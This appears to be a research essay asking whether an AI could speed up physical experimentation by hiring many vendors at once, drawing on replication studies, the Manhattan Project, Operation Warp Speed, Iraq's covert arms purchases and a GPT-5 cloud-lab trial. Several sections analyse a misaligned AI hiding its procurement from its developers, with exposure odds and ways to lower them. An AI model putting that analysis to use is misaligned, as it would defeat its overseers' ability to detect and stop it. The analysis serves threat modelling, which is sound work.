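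None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the organisers to write a full step-by-step protocol without asking the original authors. Some papers left out only catalogue numbers and a few settings, but ten experiments lacked details as basic as when the researchers had taken their measurements. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used". The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied.

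Reed complained that the text used to train AI models describes tasks without recording the steps, and these papers support his claim. An AI that learned biology from them would lack the same details and would have to guess them, find them by experiment, or write to the authors, who would then know what it was working on. The papers date from 2010 to 2012, though, and many journals have since tightened their rules on reporting methods.

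### What happened once work began

Each experiment reached the laboratory with a complete protocol that expert reviewers had approved, and often with the original materials. Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 (67%) still needed changes. The project made all the changes needed in 21 of those 51, some in 18, and none in 12. Errington and colleagues found no sign that small problems were easier to fix than large ones.

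In one experiment, a laboratory couldn't detect the glow meant to show tumour growth in mice, although the disease was clearly advancing. It selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, then completed the work. The plan for another experiment required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new materials and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, and the organisers stopped the experiment because costs kept rising.

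Each repair followed a failure nobody had foreseen, so it needed at least one more round. A buyer could save time here by sending ten different repairs to ten laboratories at once, but it couldn't order them until it had learned from the first failure what needed repairing.

On average, a paper took 197 weeks, or nearly four years, to go from selection to an accepted final report. Vendors were quick to find. Science Exchange already had a standard contract with all of them, and quotes arrived after an average of six days. The experiments themselves took 90 weeks, and preparing for them took another 12. If an AI had eliminated the other 95 weeks, which people spent on design, review, analysis and writing, the process would still have taken 102 weeks, making it less than twice as fast. Some of those 102 weeks were probably avoidable, since the organisers staggered the experiments instead of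 running them all at once.

The organisers first budgeted $25,000 a paper, raised the estimate to about $42,000 by the time data collection began, and ultimately spent an average of $52,574. The 29 papers cost about $1.5 million in total, or roughly $30,000 per completed experiment, excluding the organisers' own staff and suppliers' gifts and discounts. At $30,000 each, sixty attempts would cost $1.8 million, compared with $120,000 at the invented price of $2,000 for a pump coating.

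### What another vendor could have fixed

Hiring another vendor helps if the first makes a mistake, lacks an instrument or has never used the technique. But it can't supply a detail that only the original authors know, reproduce an effect that never existed, or speed up the authors' lawyers. In one case the authors had agreed to share a material, but the two sides still hadn't completed the legal agreement after more than a year, and the project made the material again from scratch.

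The project mostly tried each experiment only once, so it can't show how often each of these problems was to blame, but the results of the 50 completed experiments offer some clues. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, a companion paper from 2021, reports that these experiments tested 158 effects. Among positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the repeats. Of the 112 effects that the researchers could judge by five yes-or-no criteria, 46% passed at least three.

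Unskilled vendors don't seem to be the main reason. The researchers found that success did not consistently depend on whether they used a contract firm or a university facility, whether they had the original materials, or how well the original authors had explained their methods. If the vendors had mainly lacked tacit knowledge, better explanations from the original authors should probably have helped. With only 23 papers, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

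Psychologists had the same argument after a similar project. Critics said the people who repeated the studies had done them badly. Other researchers then tried again, using protocols that specialists and the original authors had reviewed, and got results no closer to the originals than the first attempts had.

Many of the original claims, then, were plausibly wrong or exaggerated. This is another source of common-cause failure for an AI that designs from published research. Larger original effects tended to hold up better than small ones, so an AI could avoid some of the weaker findings by favoring large effects, and it could screen thousands of papers this way with little effort.

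### Whether good advice can replace practice

The vendors in the cancer project were professionals, but a buyer might hope that less experienced vendors could do as well with an AI available to answer questions at every step.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of help. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use ordinary internet sources and 77 to use the same sources plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

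Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out that the models greatly reduced the completion rate or that they more than doubled it.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In one fairly routine task, 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with the models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the language-model group. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the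 tasks and estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to put into words. The language models were good at listing the steps of a standard procedure and much worse at specifying the right materials. People who used the models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's.

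An AI buyer might do better than the models in this trial did. The beginners had to think of the right questions, whereas an AI buyer could take the lead, ask for photographs and correct mistakes as they happened. Current models are also more capable than those of mid-2025. But 60% of the language-model group already uploaded pictures, and in the one task where the researchers checked, people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed.

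### Five centres and one protocol

Even skilled laboratories with complete instructions and the same materials can get widely different results. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (2019), Niepel, Hafner and colleagues had five American research centres measure how eight drugs affect the growth of one type of human breast cell. Every centre received a detailed protocol and identical cells, drugs and additives. In the first comparison, the centres' figures for one of the main results, the dose that halves the cells' growth rate, differed by up to 200-fold for the same drug.

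Repeat measurements within one centre agreed closely, so careless handling wasn't the main problem there. Niepel and colleagues expected genetic differences between stocks of the cells to matter, but these turned out to have less effect than moving a single stock from one centre to another. The important causes were choices that had looked harmless:

- One centre measured a chemical that living cells contain instead of counting the cells under a microscope. The two methods agreed well for one drug and badly for two others, which changed the cells' size or chemistry without killing them.
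- Some centres' image software counted dead cells as living ones, or counted a cell with several nuclei more than once.
- Cells grew unevenly across the plastic plates, partly because liquid evaporated faster near the edges.

Comparing the five centres didn't reveal what was going wrong, although the researchers had hoped it would, because most of the odd results didn't recur when they looked for the cause. One centre had to study the test itself, changing one thing at a time. Sixty reports may therefore not give a buyer much more information than one. If they conflict, they may show that something is wrong without showing what, and the buyer then needs more rounds of work to find out.

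The centres needed at least three stages to reach agreement: a first comparison, a series of controlled experiments at one centre, and a final comparison. By the end, the standard error (how far off an estimate is likely to be) was within about 1.5-fold for 90% of the doses that a newly hired technician measured at the lead centre. Across all the centres, it was within about 2.5-fold. One centre still used the chemical measurement, and its results were further from the lead centre's. Niepel and colleagues estimate that reproducible methods add about 20% to the cost of a large study of this kind.

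One result of the study also favours remote buyers. The new technician had never done this kind of test and worked two years after the first measurements, but got results as consistent as the earlier ones by using the protocol and the centre's robots. Instructions and machines can replace a good deal of practice once somebody has done the slow work of finding out what matters, but nobody has done that work yet for a really new product.

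### Three laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative came closer to parallel commissioning because it asked several laboratories to repeat each experiment. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, published before the work began, the organisers planned to repeat 60 to 100 experiments, each in at least three laboratories. They had a grant of about $275,000 and expected results in 2021.

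The first full results appeared in 2025, in the preprint *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. Fifty-six laboratories had carried out 143 repeats of 56 experiments, using three common methods. An independent committee accepted only 96 of the repeats as valid, which left 47 experiments with at least one valid repeat. At this rate, a buyer who wanted three valid results for each variant would have to order between four and five on average.

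The committee's decisions also allow a rough check on whether laboratories fail independently. It rejected about a third of the repeats. If every experiment went to two or three laboratories and the rejections fell at random, about four of the 56 experiments would have ended up with no valid repeat, or perhaps nearer six if some experiments went to only one laboratory. The actual number was nine. The difference is small and might be luck, but it fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some jobs are hard for everybody.

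Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers used. At the median, the original effects were 60% larger than those in the repeats, and the original measurements varied 60% less relative to their average. An AI that learned what to expect from published papers would therefore expect cleaner data than its vendors could deliver, and might order too few samples to detect a real effect.

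### Telling a better recipe from a better shop

These studies show a problem for a buyer who sends each variant to a different vendor. If one pump coating lasts twice as long as another, the reason may be the recipe or the shop that applied it. The simplest remedy is to have every shop also apply the same standard coating as a control, so that the buyer can compare each new coating with the standard one from the same shop.

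Suppose recipe A really lasts twice as long as recipe B. Results for the same recipe typically vary by a factor of two between shops, and by about 25% between jobs in the same shop. (These are invented figures, and the variation follows the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The buyer has these options:

| Plan | Jobs | Chance that A looks better |
|---|---|---|
| A in one shop, B in another | 2 | 75% |
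| A in two shops, B in two others | 4 | 83% |
| A and a control in one shop, B and a control in another | 4 | 93% |
| A and B in the same shop | 2 | 98% |

If the buyer sends each of two recipes to a different shop, the buyer picks the wrong recipe a quarter of the time. Adding controls works better than adding shops. Without controls, the buyer would have to send each recipe to five shops, ten jobs in total, to pick the right one 93% of the time.

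The problem gets worse with more variants. If a buyer sent sixty equally good recipes to sixty shops, the best result would typically be more than five times the average because of differences between shops and ordinary variation. With a control in every shop, the best recipe would still seem about twice as good as the average. A buyer without controls could easily use its second round to test variations of a recipe that had merely gone to a good shop.

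This matters less if success is obvious. If every ordinary coating rusts within a week and one lasts a year, the buyer can identify the better coating without a control. But the buyer still can't tell whether bad recipes caused the 59 failures, so it learns less from them about what to try next.

Controls also use up jobs that could test recipes. If the buyer uses half of its sixty jobs for controls, and each recipe has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to 79%. The buyer needs fewer controls if each shop tests several recipes against the same one. If twelve shops each run four recipes and one control, the buyer can test 48 recipes with the same sixty jobs, for a 91% chance of at least one success.

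A control can't correct an error that affects only some variants. In the study by Niepel and colleagues, the chemical measurement closely matched the cell count for one drug, so a buyer who used that drug as the control would have trusted the figures for all the others. The buyer could use several different controls, or have every vendor send its samples to one tester. A single tester would make the results easier to compare, but any mistake in the test would affect all of them. The buyer could also ask for the raw measurements and analyse them all in the same way, which would have prevented the disagreement over dead cells. An AI could do this more easily than most human buyers, if the vendors' software lets them export the data.

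Using fewer vendors lets the buyer share controls among recipes and reduces the risk of exposure. If each vendor has a 1% chance of ending the effort, sixty shops with one recipe each give a 52% chance of getting a working coating without being stopped. Twelve shops with four recipes and a control each give an 81% chance, if a shop is no more likely to report five jobs than one. But one faulty oven can then ruin four recipes, and a small shop may have to coat its five pumps one after another.

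## Case histories of buyers who paid many contractors at once

Governments have sometimes paid several contractors to work on the same problem at once because they could not wait. The United States did this to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s and to get COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Iraq, which had to hide what it was buying, spread its weapons purchases over many foreign companies in the 1980s. Unlike the pump coating, these cases have real prices and delays. The important details in each case are how different the contractors' approaches were, how much slow work remained after the buyer had hired them all, which failures they shared, and who noticed when something was wrong.

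### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US government. Its largest industrial task was to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. According to Scherer, the government was supporting five approaches in May 1942 and expected each to cost about $100 million.

James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, wrote that month that five methods looked equally promising. He expected unforeseen delays to make some six months or a year slower than others. If the managers dropped two or three, he warned, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

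Conant's argument allows a rough estimate of what the extra methods were worth. Suppose each method independently suffers a delay that is equally likely to be anything from nothing to twelve months. The average delay of the fastest one is then:

| Methods pursued | Average delay of the fastest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 months |
| 3 | 3 months |
| 4 | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 2 months |

Adding a second method saves two months, and adding a fifth saves about twelve days. Lenfle reports that economists at RAND in the 1950s also saw little value in more than three or four parallel trials. Even an unlimited number of methods could save only six months in this example, and the whole project took just under three years.

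Some methods failed completely, and the experts could not predict which ones would. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the two favourites of December 1941 proved too difficult, and the government cancelled its plant eleven months later. A buyer who had backed only one of those favourites, picked at random, would have had a 50% chance of losing about a year.

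#### What the extra routes could not speed up

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, also saved time by overlapping steps that engineers normally take in order. By November 1942, the managers had decided, with very little information, to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-size factories. Groves asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, expecting an answer like 25% or 50%. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

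Overlapping steps, like guessing two steps of the six-step task together, removes a round if the guess is right and wastes money if it is wrong. Project managers today usually avoid it. *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (Acquisition Talk, 2020) quotes a paper that describes experienced managers reacting with distaste when they hear how much the project relied on trial and error.

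In spring 1944, every route was in trouble. The project had missed all its original delivery dates, and no method of enriching uranium had reached the level it needed. Plutonium production was further along, but in April the laboratory at Los Alamos received its first samples from a reactor, and tests showed that its preferred bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium. Earlier measurements on tiny samples made by another process had not revealed how serious the problem was.

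This is a clear case of serial depth, because the laboratory needed the material to discover the problem, and somebody had to build a reactor to produce the material. Starting ten more designs in 1943 would not have led to the discovery any sooner, although it might have made it more likely that one of them would still be workable after the discovery.

A small group at Los Alamos had been developing a backup design alongside the first, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised nearly the whole staff around it in two weeks. The group had already done many rounds of experiments, so the laboratory did not start from nothing. Oppenheimer also kept the people and equipment from the abandoned plutonium work available for another month, in case the measurements were wrong.

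#### Rivals that became stages

The managers rescued uranium production by combining methods, an option that the usual models of parallel research leave out. In June 1944, Oppenheimer suggested bringing back a method the managers had rejected at the start. It could not compete with the others, but its slightly enriched product could give them a better starting material. A contractor got 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By April 1945, the managers had confirmed that using three methods in sequence worked best.

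Scherer counts four approaches that the government carried into production. In Lenfle's timeline, one of the methods in use at the end had been added late, so the project did not simply start with five and drop one.

Lenfle argues that Nelson and later writers wrongly treated parallel research as a choice from a list fixed at the start. Managers can also move people between paths, combine paths, or add new ones. The uranium methods were easy to combine because they all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment. Two pump coatings with incompatible chemistry would be harder to combine.

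An AI buyer would have one of the advantages that Lenfle considers essential, a manager who understands every path and can compare them. But it would lack another that Oppenheimer had, a skilled staff that he could move to different problems overnight and that met every week to discuss the whole laboratory's work. An AI with twenty separate vendors could redirect its money in a second, but the vendor it chose might have no experience with the new task. If the AI held similar weekly meetings, the vendors could also share what they knew about their customer.

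#### What it cost and who knew

The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts its peak spending at about 0.4% of US economic output, a share worth roughly $80 billion a year when the paper was written.

Levin and Maas also explain why so much money helped. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into known parts, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that separate teams could work on at once. They call this the problem's "surface area". They think that if the government had spent even 40% of the country's output on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. No one can test that claim, but it fits the models of search, in which extra vendors help only if the buyer can already list what they should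 try.

The public did not learn about the bomb until August 1945. Soviet intelligence learned of it much earlier from scientists inside the project, but the work continued because nobody who knew could or would stop it.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defence departments, announced in May 2020, to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. It supported six vaccine candidates on three platforms (methods of making the immune system respond to a virus). Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, viral-vector vaccines deliver those instructions inside a different, harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself. The table draws on *COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

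| Company | Platform | US status in late March 2021 | Who made the vaccine | Who filled the vials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | Authorised 11 December 2020 | Pfizer | Pfizer |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised 18 December 2020 | Lonza | Baxter, Catalent |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Authorised 27 February 2021 | Emergent | Catalent, Grand River, PCI |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | First results from final-stage trials | Emergent | AMRI, PCI |
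| Novavax | Protein | Final-stage results from Britain only | AGC, Fuji | Jubilant HollisterStier, Par |
| Sanofi | Protein | Still in a second-stage trial | Fuji | Not yet started |

The first authorisation came about seven months after the government announced the programme. Novavax's came in July 2022, and AstraZeneca and Sanofi never received US authorisation for these vaccines.

Companies that used the same platform tended to have similar results. The two mRNA vaccines were authorised a week apart, and both protein vaccines were late. Three pairs of companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what a buyer should expect if much of the risk comes from the platform. A third mRNA vaccine would probably have been a weaker hedge than a candidate on another platform.

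Parallel funding did not remove the slow rounds of testing. An earlier GAO audit, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), found that the companies followed traditional development practices with some changes, such as overlapping some stages. They still tested the vaccines in animals and then in increasingly large groups of people. Having six candidates made it more likely that at least one would pass, but each still had to go through the trials. Pfizer finished first, and it had taken no government money for development, only a promise to buy its doses. So the government's payments for parallel development cannot explain when the first vaccine succeeded, although they may explain why a second succeeded a week later.

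#### Paying before the results

Between March and November 2020, the government awarded about $12.8 billion for development and an initial 600 million doses. By mid-March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion.

The US government used different terms with different companies. Pfizer would receive $19.50 a dose, but only for doses it delivered after authorisation. Moderna received $430 million for trials and other development, and then a $1.2 billion production contract with milestone payments. It could also earn an extra $3 a dose, or $300 million for the first 100 million doses, if it got authorisation by the end of January 2021.

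The government protected its money by paying Pfizer only for success, but it learned less. The five companies that took development money let officials into their factories to look for problems, while Pfizer did not have to. This matters for the reply's third premise, that a buyer needs one success and loses only the price of the failures. A buyer also wants to know why the failures happened, and a vendor paid only for a working product has little reason to explain.

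Factories then became the main bottleneck. The programme had aimed to produce 300 million doses by January 2021, but the two authorised companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month, as Craven (2021) reports in *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal*.

The six companies also had suppliers in common, despite their separate contracts. Emergent made vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. Catalent filled vials for Moderna and Janssen, PCI did so for Janssen and AstraZeneca, and Fuji worked for Novavax and Sanofi. Grouping the companies that shared a contractor leaves only three groups, one of which is Pfizer alone. The companies also competed for raw materials. One material became scarce after a fire at an American factory and an explosion at a foreign one, according to GAO. The government used its legal powers to put vaccine orders first, which began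 to crowd out makers of other medicines.

### One plant behind two vaccines

The most serious shared failure happened at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) traces it in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions*, a congressional staff report based largely on internal emails.

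The government, as the buyer, helped make two different vaccines from competing companies depend on the same plant. In May 2020, it gave Emergent a $628 million contract to support vaccine manufacturing, and officials recommended Emergent's plant to both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. The companies signed their own contracts with Emergent in July, worth $482 million and $174 million.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already reported in April 2020 that the plant did not train employees properly for their tasks or do enough to keep products separate. Both vaccine companies inspected the plant in June and found weaknesses in how it prevented contamination, but they accepted Emergent's plans to fix them. That same month, an Emergent executive privately told a colleague that it was "a huge understatement" to say the quality systems had room to improve. The plant began making AstraZeneca's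 vaccine commercially in late July, before it had corrected all the faults.

In October and November, Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who partly blamed poor cleaning. A consultant warned Emergent in November that some of its work broke manufacturing rules. In December, contamination and faulty equipment ruined about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

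In February 2021, Emergent postponed a visit that Johnson & Johnson's quality staff had requested. About an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that marked two containers as having a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening.

The worst failure came to light on 5 March, when Johnson & Johnson found that a batch had failed a test. Later tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it. Emergent told AstraZeneca and the government three weeks later. The failure affected about 15 million doses, and the plant had been the only American site making Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, according to Buntz (2022). In April, the government permanently ended AstraZeneca's production there and paused Johnson & Johnson's until the summer.

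Production restarted in August 2021, but the problems continued. Johnson & Johnson first rejected or abandoned six of the fifteen new batches, and by August 2022 it had told Congress that the others were unusable too. The losses, including those in the subcommittee's update, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions ...* (2022), were:

| Cause | Doses lost |
|---|---|
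| Quality failures in late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Doses that expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| First batches rejected after the restart | 90 million |
| Remaining batches from after the restart | 135 million |
| Total | 525 million |

The FDA released about 180 million doses, so only around a quarter of the plant's output was usable. These figures are estimates because the number of doses per batch varies. The report also has a political slant, since staff of the Democratic majority wrote it and it repeatedly contrasts the decisions of the Trump and Biden administrations. But regulators in the European Union, Canada and South Africa also found in 2022 that the plant did not meet their standards.

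#### Why so many warnings did so little

By the end of 2020, the FDA, another government agency, both customers and Emergent's own consultant had found serious faults. Each reported them to somebody, but production continued. Robert Kadlec, the health official responsible for preparedness, later told the subcommittee that nobody had told him about the early findings or several later inspections. An AI that received all the reports would probably have connected them sooner, but it would not have learned about the hidden tags unless somebody at the plant had told it.

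The government also had defence department staff at the plant. GAO reports that they were still doing quality control in March 2021 because Emergent had not hired enough staff of its own. An AI that depended on emails and photographs would find it harder to tell that a vendor was cleaning badly.

Sharing a plant exposed both vaccines to the same risks and added a new one, since AstraZeneca's vaccine could not have contaminated Johnson & Johnson's if the two had been in different buildings. A pump buyer could face the same problem if its two vendors send their spraying to the same subcontractor without telling the buyer. The buyer would pay for two attempts, believing they were independent, when each might spoil the other.

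The programme survived because Pfizer and Moderna did not use the Emergent plant. GAO expected them to supply enough doses for 200 million people by the end of May 2021, about three quarters of American adults. If the government had backed only the two viral-vector vaccines, one badly run factory could have stopped most of the country's supply.

### How many vaccines to pay for

Some economists thought governments should have bought on a much larger scale. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models which combination of vaccines countries should invest in. It argues that buyers should pay for factories directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while still rewarding companies for speed. In a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same name (2021), one of the team recalls advising rich countries to spend a total of $100 billion or more on capacity. Governments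 listened to some of the advice, but the price shocked them.

A simple example shows how shared failure affects the number of candidates worth buying. Suppose there is a 90% chance that any vaccine against the disease is possible. If so, each platform has a 60% chance of working, and each candidate on a working platform has a 50% chance. (These are invented figures.) A single candidate then has a 27% chance of success, and the buyer's options include:

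| Candidates | Platforms | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | 79% |
| 12 | 3 | 82% |
| 30 | 3 | 84% |

If all six candidates were independent, the chance would be 85%. With three platforms, even thirty candidates would not quite reach that. Spreading six candidates over three platforms instead of one raises the chance by 22 percentage points and need not cost more. Using six platforms adds only four more points, and in practice the fourth, fifth and sixth would probably be less promising than the first three.

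Going from six candidates to twelve on the same three platforms raises the chance of a success by about seven percentage points. If each candidate costs $1.6 billion, roughly what Moderna received for development and its first 100 million doses, the extra six cost nearly $10 billion. That is worthwhile if a success is worth more than about $130 billion. A vaccine in a pandemic is worth well over that, especially since extra successful candidates also supply extra doses. The economists' advice to buy on a huge scale depended on the enormous losses from delay, so it doesn't apply to an AI that can wait.

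### Iraq's purchases before 1991

A misaligned AI might have to hide from its own government, which neither American programme had to do. Iraq is a closer comparison in this respect, because during the 1980s it secretly tried to develop nuclear weapons and other arms, and bought equipment from companies in many countries.

Some suppliers became suspicious. In 1988, a Californian manufacturer told American customs about an enquiry for electrical components, and a joint investigation with Britain led to arrests at Heathrow Airport in March 1990. Also in 1988, British engineering firms asked their government about an Iraqi order for very large steel tubes, and officials let the order go ahead. The tubes were parts of an enormous gun, and most had reached Iraq by the time British customs officers seized the rest in April 1990.

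Neither discovery ended Iraq's weapons programmes. The nuclear programme lasted about a decade, until the Gulf War of 1991 and the United Nations inspections that followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, but learned only after the war how much Iraq was doing elsewhere. This embarrassed the countries that had supplied the equipment, and in 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed to control exports of many products with both civilian and nuclear uses.

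The chance that at least one supplier would report Iraq, which is what the exposure formula estimates, turned out to be high, but the reports had limited and slow effects. One led to arrests after about eighteen months, and the other had almost no effect for two years. Iraq's case is closer to one where a report stops only the order it concerns than to one where any report ends the whole effort.

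An AI may be in a weaker position than Iraq was. Foreign customs officers could arrest Iraq's agents but could not shut down its government. An AI's developers might be able to shut it down after a single convincing report, if the report reached them and they still controlled the system.

Buying from many suppliers did not solve Iraq's technical problems quickly either. After about ten years, Iraq had still not built a nuclear weapon, despite having a state's money and its own scientists and factories. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from the difficulty of the work.

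### How far an AI's position would differ

People remember the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed partly because they worked. Levin and Maas mention a less famous American project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build what people would now call human-level AI. They think the government misjudged how far the science had come. A fair sample of expensive, urgent projects would include many more like this one and probably make money and parallel work look less effective.

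Historians know only about the covert buyers who were exposed, as with Hagen's conspiracies, so the Iraqi case may make exposure look more likely than it is.

The two successful programmes also had the open support of a powerful government. Operation Warp Speed could give its contractors priority for scarce materials and bring in army engineers to help upgrade factories. Its contracts with five of the six companies also let it transfer production to another manufacturer if the company stopped making its vaccine. Officials admitted that a transfer might take too long to be useful, because the new manufacturer would need the right equipment and expertise. The clause also did not cover a company that kept producing but had quality problems.

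An AI without government support could pay suppliers more for faster service, but it could not order them to put it first. It could hire people to inspect its vendors, and they might catch problems like the dirty floors and poor training that AstraZeneca's specialists found, though those specialists arrived only after the first batches had failed. Each inspector would also be another person who knew about the work.

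## What AI systems order from the physical world now, and what vendors check

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a trial in which an AI model designed thousands of experiments and robots ran them side by side in a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that clients control remotely through software. The trial closely resembled hiring many vendors at once, except that one vendor did nearly all the work.

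### Six rounds at one cloud laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes an attempt to make a protein more cheaply without growing living cells. The process needs a mixture of cell extract, DNA and many other ingredients, such as salts and energy sources. Small changes to the mixture can have large effects that are hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture produced.

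OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the recipes. The robots used plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, enough for four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls. After each round, GPT-5 received the results and designed the next set.

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results or example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
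| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, a rival's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | More results |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A different way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

OpenAI's announcement of the trial, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives totals of more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates. The paper's discussion uses similar numbers, but its results section lists 480 plates and 29,527 recipes. The lower totals are probably safer to use, since the table adds up to 480 plates and about 28,000 recipes.

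The laboratory tested thousands of recipes at once and still took six rounds and six months. The first round was the second largest, but GPT-5 had no earlier results to learn from, and none of the round's 7,502 recipes beat the record. The first recipes to beat the record for small plates came in round 4. This roughly matches the models of search, which predict that a few large rounds can replace thousands of single trials but that one round is not enough.

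The trial can't show how much of the progress came from learning between rounds, because the team changed so many things before round 4. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came when GPT-5 got the internet, the rival's paper and better raw materials all at once. A fairer test would have kept the tools and raw materials fixed for all six rounds.

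The rounds also took much longer than the experiments. A reaction normally took 20 hours, but the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and the first three took about twice as long. Most of that time must have gone to other work, such as preparing materials and solving problems. A buyer may find it easier to shorten a round that is mostly preparation than one that is mostly a ten-day salt bath.

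#### What people did

People chose the problem, set the limits of the search, wrote all the robots' instructions, loaded the ingredients and removed the used plates. GPT-5 could only choose recipes within those limits, and software rejected any design the laboratory could not physically carry out.

People also solved the main practical problem, which was inconsistent results. In the first round, copies of the same recipe on the same plate had a typical spread of more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 noted the problem, but Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand, found that some came out of solution or were hard for the machines to dispense accurately, and changed them. The typical spread then fell to 17%. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

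A second vendor with the same liquids would probably have had the same trouble. GPT-5's own mistakes also affected many recipes at once. In one design, its code converted units wrongly and ruined the whole plate, because every well it filled got only two kinds of sugar and none of the other ingredients it was supposed to choose. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors, though the software had already thrown out many faulty designs.

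The quick test also didn't match the conditions that mattered, because it used tiny wells instead of larger tubes. Mixtures usually make less protein in the wells, probably because they get less oxygen. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the wells. The team found it only by picking a varied group of promising recipes and retesting them in tubes by hand. A buyer who relied only on the quick test could have missed it.

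Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University held the previous record, told *Scientific American* that the result was "a pretty big deal". Buntz reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 had suggested the cheaper ingredients behind Jewett's record before it saw his paper, so it wasn't just copying. Still, GPT-5 tested about 24 times as many recipes as the 1,231 Jewett's team had tested, and it could start its last three rounds from his recipe.

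Smith and colleagues then used one of the new recipes to make twelve other proteins. Six appeared clearly in a standard test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The search had found a good recipe for one protein, and the others might need more rounds of searching.

### What larger batches buy

Researchers call a laboratory self-driving if software picks the experiments and machines carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much this speeds up the search for better materials. They use an acceleration factor:

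experiments needed with the usual method / experiments needed with the software.

If random testing needs 120 experiments to find a coating that lasts five years and the software needs 20, the factor is six, which was also the median in the reviewed studies. The factor is a ratio of experiments, not rounds, so it would be six whether the software's 20 experiments took one round or twenty.

Random testing, the most common comparison in the review, is also a weak baseline, because an experienced chemist would usually do better. Most of the studies replayed old data instead of running new experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that parallel instruments, easier tests and uncounted human work can all inflate such figures, and recommends reporting the extra equipment separately from any gain in speed.

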